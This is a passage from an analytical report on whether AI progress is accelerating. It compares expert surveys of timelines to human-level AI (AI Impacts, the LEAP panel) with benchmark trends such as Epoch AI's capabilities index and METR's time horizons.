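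The remaining factor of 2.6 corresponds to a small difference in the answers, roughly that between 5% and 12% for someone with 20 years in a field. The choice of subfields could easily produce a difference of that size. Hanson's respondents included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, whereas the 2016 survey went only to authors at machine learning conferences, where progress was fastest. Hanson also asked about fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, which the 2016 survey did not. The samples were also small, with eight veterans in one and fifteen answers in the other, so chance alone could account for much of the difference.

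### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated both questions. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same three levels and the same choice between the first and second halves of the respondent's time in the area. That survey drew 738 responses from authors at the two original conferences, and the 2023 survey drew 2,778 from authors at six publication venues, though each question went to only some of them.

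| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

The share reporting acceleration fell between 2016 and 2022, which can happen without progress slowing, because respondents reported only the direction of change and not its size. A field in which everyone saw a slight speed-up would score higher than one in which 60% saw an enormous one. The repeated majorities are more informative. In the 2023 survey, respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so a typical respondent was comparing the periods before and after early 2021. If typical respondents were right in both 2016 and 2023, progress sped up at least twice, in the early 2010s and around 2021.

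Some of these answers may reflect memory, since recent results are fresher in people's minds. Researchers also understand more of what is happening in an area in the second half of their time there. But people don't automatically favour the recent past, since two of the nine who told Hanson about their field's speed said it had slowed down.

The answers about distance changed more. Extrapolated at a constant rate, the 2016 answers gave a median of 40 years until human-level AI, and the 2023 answers gave 19 years, or 2042. Seven years of steady progress would have reduced the 40 years to 33, so the 2023 forecast was 14 years earlier than constant progress implies.

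Shorter careers alone cannot explain the drop. If respondents had still answered "an eighth", the fall in the median career from six years to five would have reduced the result from about 42 years to 35. Reaching 19 years requires an answer of about 21%. Researchers in 2023 therefore seem to have seen more of the distance covered in less time, averaging about four percentage points a year compared with two in 2016. The four additional venues complicate the comparison, but their respondents held similar opinions to the rest. The formula assumes a constant rate, so a doubling between two surveys is good evidence against using the formula unadjusted.

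### What has happened to the subfields

Language is the clearest case of a subfield reaching human level much sooner than its experts' answers implied. Cardie's answer of 20% in 2013 implied human level in 2093, and Kautz's 10% in 2016 implied 2196. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025. That assessment may not cover everything the subfield studies, but the remaining gaps are far smaller than 80% or 90% of the distance to human level. Models also now describe ordinary videos fluently, whereas Hanson's favourite program of 2012 produced a true sentence about a quarter of the time.

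Cardie and Kautz may have judged the past correctly, and the mistake may be the assumption of a constant rate, especially for Kautz, who said that progress had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years. But allowing for acceleration corrects the forecasts only if it was very strong. Under the exponential formula, Cardie's answer leads to human level in 2025 if the second decade of her 20 years brought 3.6 times as much progress as the first. Kautz's answer requires a ratio of about 13. The field may have sped up that much, or it may have come further than either of them thought.

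Constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions (as in timetabling), had passed human level before Hanson started asking. In 2014, Norvig considered fact retrieval to be past human level too, because search engines could find far more relevant material than people could. Neither made AI as a whole much more human-like, but a rule that dates human-level AI by the median subfield gives them the same weight as language.

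AI's visual abilities are uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Survey answers that report slow progress are most likely to hold up in robotics, because robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less skilfully than people do. Even there, "under 1% in 20 years" would be a poor basis for expecting the rest to take another two thousand years.

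How far AI has come in explanation depends on what counts as explanation. Models can explain almost anything clearly, which would surely count as more than Husfeldt's 0.5%. But a model can explain photosynthesis well without giving a true account of how it reached its own decision. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

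Analogical reasoning and knowledge representation are hard to score for another reason. Much of the older work in these subfields used structures that researchers designed by hand, such as logical statements and maps between concepts. Language models draw analogies and answer factual questions after training on huge amounts of text, mostly without such structures. Even if a specialist in 2012 was right that the subfield's own methods had covered only 5% of the distance, the 380-year estimate would have been wrong, because the progress came from a different method.

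## Surveys that ask for dates and for future speed

In the same questionnaires, AI Impacts asked researchers directly when HLMI would arrive and how fast technology would advance afterward. Their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, though not on an extrapolation formula.

### HLMI dates from 2016 to 2023

Researchers have run four large surveys of authors who publish at leading AI conferences. The table shows the years by which respondents, taken together, gave a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation.

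| Survey | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | – | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

In AI Impacts' surveys, each person gave three points, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The 50% year is the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than the middle respondent's answer.

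The 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the usual definition of HLMI with a looser one, so its milestone covers machines that can do "every or almost every task" people can do now. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of its data not directly comparable with the other surveys, though the looser definition did not produce an earlier date.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The venues added in 2023 can't explain the shift, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that HLMI dates from respondents at those venues differed by only about three months from those at the original two.

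### The gap between tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, instead of asking them about HLMI. An occupation is fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task. But respondents put it 69 years later in 2023, and 104 years later in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it describes HLMI as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. That looser definition comes from the older questionnaire and makes the gap look more reasonable than it is.

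Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, puts the 2023 survey's 25% date for HLMI in the early 2030s, while respondents gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037. For fear of disruption to explain the gap on its own, respondents would have to think science had at least a 60% chance of being seriously disrupted by 2037, because a smaller risk would not bring a 25% chance down to 10%.

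A more likely explanation is that concrete jobs seem harder to automate than "every task" in the abstract. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers alone than for HLMI. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work, or considered adoption despite the instructions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not settle the cause.

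Smaller changes of wording matter too. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the chance of HLMI by certain years, and the other half for the years at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first version gave a 50% chance after 34 years (2057) and the second after 17 years (2040). Either could have been the headline date if AI Impacts had used only one version.

A single date such as 2047 is therefore partly a product of the questionnaire. Changes in the answers to one fixed question should be more trustworthy, because the wording affects the earlier and later answers alike. Even so, from 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved a year earlier while the date for all occupations moved about a quarter of a century later. (The second comparison uses only 97 answers from 2016 and 202 from 2022.)

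From 2022 to 2023, the expected waits for HLMI and for full automation of occupations both shrank by a little over a third. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, which cut the wait from 38 years to 24. The full automation date moved 48 years earlier, which cut the wait from 142 years to 93. These similar proportional drops fit a lasting change of speed better than a one-off jump. The two groups of respondents may have revised their views of AI's speed by about the same amount, while starting from very different ideas of how far AI had to go.

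### Why an earlier date doesn't imply acceleration

If progress goes as expected, the wait gets one year shorter each year and the forecast date stays the same. If the wait shrinks by more than that, forecasters have decided that AI is moving faster than they thought or has less far to go. Progress has exceeded their expectations, but it has not necessarily accelerated.

Suppose a field has 60 points to go and forecasters expect it to gain 1 point a year, so they predict human level in 60 years. It then gains 2 points in a year. If they expect that pace to continue, they will predict 29 more years for the remaining 58 points, which makes the predicted date 30 years earlier. They would make the same revision whether the field had sped up from 1 point a year or had been gaining 2 all along. They would make it even if the field had slowed down from 3 points a year, as long as they had expected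 it to slow down to 1.

A field can speed up without changing the forecast date for HLMI if forecasters expected the speed-up. Something like this may have happened between 2016 and 2022. Most respondents to both surveys said that progress in their area had sped up, yet the HLMI date moved by only one year. In 2023 the share who reported a speed-up was four percentage points higher than in 2022, but the date moved by 13 years.

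A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests a persistent mistake, such as underestimating acceleration. The HLMI dates in these surveys had only one large revision, so they don't show this pattern.

Opinion can also change more than the evidence does. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both covered 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. These dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI, since respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts could compare with 2016, 15 had expected dates that moved later. Researchers seem to have been disappointed by progress on most of those tasks, even as they moved their HLMI forecasts earlier.

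### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also presented respondents with an argument for an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway improvement in AI. It starts from the assumption that AI systems "do nearly all research and development", so that better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself. Within less than five years, the argument continues, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts gives the full distribution of answers on how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct":

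| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The median answer was "about even" in both years and again in 2023, but only about a fifth of the respondents in the table chose it, and nearly half thought the argument more likely wrong than right. The word "could" also makes it easier to agree, because someone might accept that a feedback loop could have this effect while expecting a shortage of computing power to prevent it.

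A second question avoided this problem by asking how likely the loop's result was. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and estimated the chance that global technological improvement "will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of it. In all three surveys, the median was 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty, so the typical respondent expected a dramatic speed-up, but not an immediate one. Respondents thought it somewhat less likely that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions. The median was 10% for within two years, and for within thirty years it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

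These answers barely changed in seven years, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Greater belief in a feedback loop is therefore unlikely to have moved the date, although a range as wide as 41–60% could hide a modest change.

Survey results may depend on who responds. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. When AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey, it found that the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. If industry researchers in general share the views of those at the leading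 companies, the survey understates belief in explosive growth.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the small study in which eight specialists gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, also looked at what would change forecasters' minds. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median of the ten general forecasters rose from 8% to 18%, but the specialists' median rose only to 20.5%. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently saw a big difference between doing a month of research well and replacing a researcher.

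### Whether the dates fit the beliefs

Researchers who expect progress to keep accelerating should give earlier dates than a constant rate implies, but in 2023 they gave later ones. Extrapolating answers to the fraction question at a constant rate gave 19 years until human level in a typical respondent's own area, while the direct forecast for HLMI was 24 years.

Allowing for acceleration widens the difference. If the second half of a typical respondent's five-year career brought 1.5 times as much progress as the first, and the speed-up continued, the exponential formula would put human-level AI about seven years away. Respondents could reconcile this with their forecast of 24 years if they expected the speed-up to fade, or if they thought the hardest areas would lag far behind their own. The second reason is plausible, since HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task.

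The forecast date for AI being able to do an AI researcher's job is harder to reconcile with a feedback loop. If machines can do that job only after they can do everything else, automated research comes too late to help bring about HLMI. 80,000 Hours reports a median chance of 5% that AI could do the job by 2033, although the chance of HLMI by around then was about 25% in the same survey.

The 2023 medians make little sense as one person's beliefs. That person would expect machines to be able to do every task in 2047, and would think that by 2077 technology will very probably be advancing ten times as fast as before, but would not expect full automation of occupations until 2116. The 39 years from 2077 would bring as much technological progress as 390 years at the old rate, and only then could machines do jobs made up of tasks they could already do in 2047.

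Perhaps no single respondent believes all this. AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of people and reported each question's results separately. In 2023, about 300 people answered the feedback-loop question, and 1,714 gave usable answers about HLMI. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, about 180 people answered both. The published medians can't show whether people who believe in the loop expect HLMI sooner, but anyone could check this in the anonymised answers, which are public.

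That check would still be incomplete, because the question about a tenfold speed-up concerned the years after HLMI. A person can consistently expect slow progress before HLMI and an explosion after it. To test whether belief in acceleration leads people to predict earlier dates, a survey would need to ask the same people how fast they expect AI to progress before HLMI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

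AI Impacts surveyed mostly new respondents each time. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year project that surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (such as computer scientists and economists), members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on many kinds of questions.

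An early LEAP question described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and a slow scenario 28%. The institute corrected this after readers noticed that the question had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

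The two readings can differ a lot. An expert who is certain that progress will be slower, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone agrees on it. The scenario also describes how capable AI will be in 2030, so even a true probability would not show whether experts expected acceleration, because steady progress from a high enough starting point could also reach that level.

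In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. Under the panel's definition, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as a person. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

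The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, ten years later than the HLMI date from 2023, even though the target is easier in most respects. The panel includes economists and others outside AI research, and the question required most panelists to agree, so the later date doesn't show that progress since 2023 has disappointed researchers.

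The time-horizon forecasts are easier to check. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

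Beyond 2026, the panel's forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 8 hours in about September 2027. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Medians from separate questions may not describe a single path, and some panelists may not have thought in terms of doublings. Even so, the answers suggest that the panel didn't expect horizons to keep growing at the old pace, let alone faster.

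The panel did raise its expectations of AI's impact. In the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups now expected more impact by the same date, which is another form of progress exceeding expectations.

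These averages include forecasts that moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the two groups ended up with nearly the same views.

Some of the panel's benchmark forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. The miss is a little less striking because there were only 15 problems.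 GPT-5.2 solved 5 of them, and earlier models had solved 3 between them.

A group with much shorter timelines forecast benchmark scores more accurately. In early 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior, and most of those who had worked in AI reported five years of experience or less. Their median date for HLMI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that they were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 and too low on revenue growth. This counts in their favour, but people who choose to enter an AI forecasting survey may well expect AI to arrive soon. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is also only weak support for their HLMI date, which depends on AI's performance on every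 task.

The panel's eighth wave appears to be the latest large expert survey to ask for an arrival date. The ninth, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding instead. No comparable survey has yet recorded how experts' forecast dates changed after the AI results of the second half of 2026.

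## What benchmark trends show

Benchmark scores can be used to check what researchers say in surveys about the speed of AI progress. The usual method is to put models from different years on one scale, fit several curves to the best scores over time, and see which curve best predicts the scores of later models. If curves that bend upward predict better than a straight line, progress on that scale has probably accelerated.

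### Putting models on one scale

A model from 2022 and one from 2026 have hardly any useful tests in common. Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers, gets round this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

σ(a(θ − b)),

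where b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a = 1, a model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% on a question one unit easier and 88% on a question two units easier.

Suppose model A gets 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. The hard test is two units harder than the easy one. Model B takes only the hard test and gets 73%, which puts it one unit above A. B would therefore get about 95% on the easy test.

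The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI used about 40 benchmarks to score around 200 models. It acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's capability and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI used four scales in its April 2026 study: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability built from the individual questions of several mathematics benchmarks, and rescaled scores from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI rescaled the WeirdML V2 scores because models can gain marks by guessing and some questions have a ceiling below 100%. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 50%.

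### Testing curves on later models

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each scale. One fits a separate line to reasoning models, which first came out in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
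|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new constant rate, or both |
| Line with an optional break | Breaks only if the data justify the extra complexity | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by a fixed amount each year |
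| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising rate, more sharply for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models, because comparing their fit to past data would favour the more flexible curves. A quadratic with c = 0 is a straight line, so the best quadratic never fits old data worse than the best line, even if its bend only follows noise. On the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later ones, then added the next model to the fit and repeated this until the data ran out. Its main measure was the prediction error over the six months after each cut-off. It also left out one model at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it ranked first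 in at least 5% of these trials.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. By Epoch AI's later figures, only one model beat GPT-4's ECI score in the year after its March 2023 release, whereas nine models set records in the year to June 2026. Suppose the ability of models inside the companies rises steadily by 10 points a year. With one release a year, the best public model is on average six months, or 5 points, behind the best internal one. With monthly releases, it is on average two weeks, or 0.4 points, behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the best public score by about 4.6 points on average, and a chart that includes the switch shows a speedup even though progress inside the companies stayed steady.

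Epoch AI's broad conclusions stayed the same when it repeated its analysis in two ways. The first used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second used daily values interpolated between records, so that periods with many releases did not get extra weight. In the example, interpolation removes the false burst because the yearly and monthly releases all lie on the same steady line.

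### A faster pace since 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, which it reports as a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The later analysis shows that since September 2024, the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

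In the April 2026 study, three of the four scales showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single linear trend from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth scale, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on these conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in trend.

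The April 2024 date is odd, since the first reasoning models came out in September. A jump in scores that September may explain it, as OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model that month. If an analyst fits two connected lines with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a 4-point jump in September 2024 moves the point where they meet 4/(14 − 6), or half a year, earlier.

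Progress among non-reasoning models may also have accelerated. In Epoch AI's later data, their top score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in less than eleven months. If their progress did accelerate, reasoning would explain only part of the overall acceleration. Epoch AI calls the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models imperfect, because developers began using more RL and more computation per answer at about the same time.

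The first analysis starts in December 2021, which is a weakness because Epoch AI warns that ECI values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Google's GLaM, from that month, scored 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. The record in April 2024 was 127. That is a rise of about 8 points a year if GLaM's score is right, but 16 if its true score is 89, in which case progress did not accelerate.

The later data are stronger evidence of acceleration because they don't depend on GLaM. Even if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval and that of the April 2024 record-holder is at the top, the record rose by only 7.5 points a year between them, about half the pace of reasoning models. However, GPT-4 was itself a large leap, and a trend that starts just after a leap tends to look slow at first.

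### Why several curves fit

Detecting a speed-up is much easier than identifying its shape. When Epoch AI simulated a sudden doubling of the pace of progress, its method reliably detected the change within two to three months. But in the real data, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines.

For example, suppose an index gains 7 points a year for 18 months, then 14 points a year for the next 18 months. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can each fit this path to within about 1.2 points for the whole three years.

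| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 7.0 | 17.5 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 74 |
| Quadratic | 6.8 | 17.3 | 31.5 | 40.0 | 96 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 41.0 | 127 |
| Hyperbolic | 7.0 | 16.8 | 31.5 | 41.9 | 241 |

Six months after the data end, the curves' highest and lowest predictions are 3.4 points apart. The 90% interval for a single leading model's ECI score in 2026 is about 6 points wide, so half a year of new models would barely help tell the curves apart. Three years after the data end, however, the hyperbola predicts more than three times the score that the two lines do, and about a year later it goes to infinity. The fit is therefore little help to a forecaster looking several years ahead, who has to choose between the curves on other grounds, such as what caused the speed-up.

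### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon has a longer record than most benchmarks. When METR introduced it in March 2025, an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a hyperbola, so there was no clear sign yet that the doubling time was shrinking. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
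|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The revised estimate for the whole period still uses old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest those models.

The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. The models were the same, so the extra doublings come almost entirely from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

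The horizon grows faster in the later periods under both sets of tasks, so the revision increased the acceleration but did not create it. The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it rests on the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it. The interval for the revised 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question a more basic assumption of METR's method, that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending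 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, when horizons rose from about 4 minutes (GPT-4) to about 40 (o1). Some of the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But horizons kept growing quickly after models left the easy stretch. METR's revised estimates are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a doubling about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run trend.

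The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid measurements and used experts' estimates instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and also tried counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

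An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If only the strongest engineers finish the hardest tasks, their fast times make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth in horizons would be even faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

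### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra, who works at METR, considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

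The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. The width comes from the curve that METR fits to each model's results,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. This puts the 50% point at t = 2^(α/β). To locate that point, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, a few failures on the longest tasks determine the answer, and a small change in α/β multiplies the horizon.

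Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because timing them means having people do them. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Each attempt at a week-long task costs a week of a professional's pay, and METR's method uses only successful attempts. Long projects also tend to be open-ended, so software often can't grade the result.

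Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results for public models on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

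That is a little faster than the 131-day doubling time METR gave in January for models since 2023, and slower than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. The tasks have changed again, so small differences mean little. The update is evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but not clear evidence of a further speed-up on this measure.

### Work that a program cannot check

All three scales on which Epoch AI found acceleration are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming. A program can check answers in both fields, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, and AI companies have set out to improve their models in both. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other fields.

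METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

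These results show how capable the models are now but give little evidence of how fast they are improving. A model that went from useless to nearly acceptable in a year would also have failed. METR found similar exponential trends when it measured time horizons in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. That suggests the growth isn't limited to programming, but an exponential trend is not an accelerating one. Most of these other measures also need answers that someone can score reliably.

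Repeated measurements of real work would be better evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons analysts infer from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

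The second finding bears directly on the rate of progress, but it covers only four months. The comparison also uses horizons inferred from another index rather than measured by METR. And employees probably give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improve. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office, but they are weaker evidence that AI progress on real work hasn't accelerated.

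Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, even though it consists of programming tasks whose answers a program checks. This complicates the idea that progress accelerates wherever a program can check the answers. If the result holds, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work that companies train for. If some kind of work necessary for HLMI is still improving at the old rate, faster progress in mathematics won't bring HLMI forward unless it also helps researchers speed up that work.

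### Whether the speed-up is temporary

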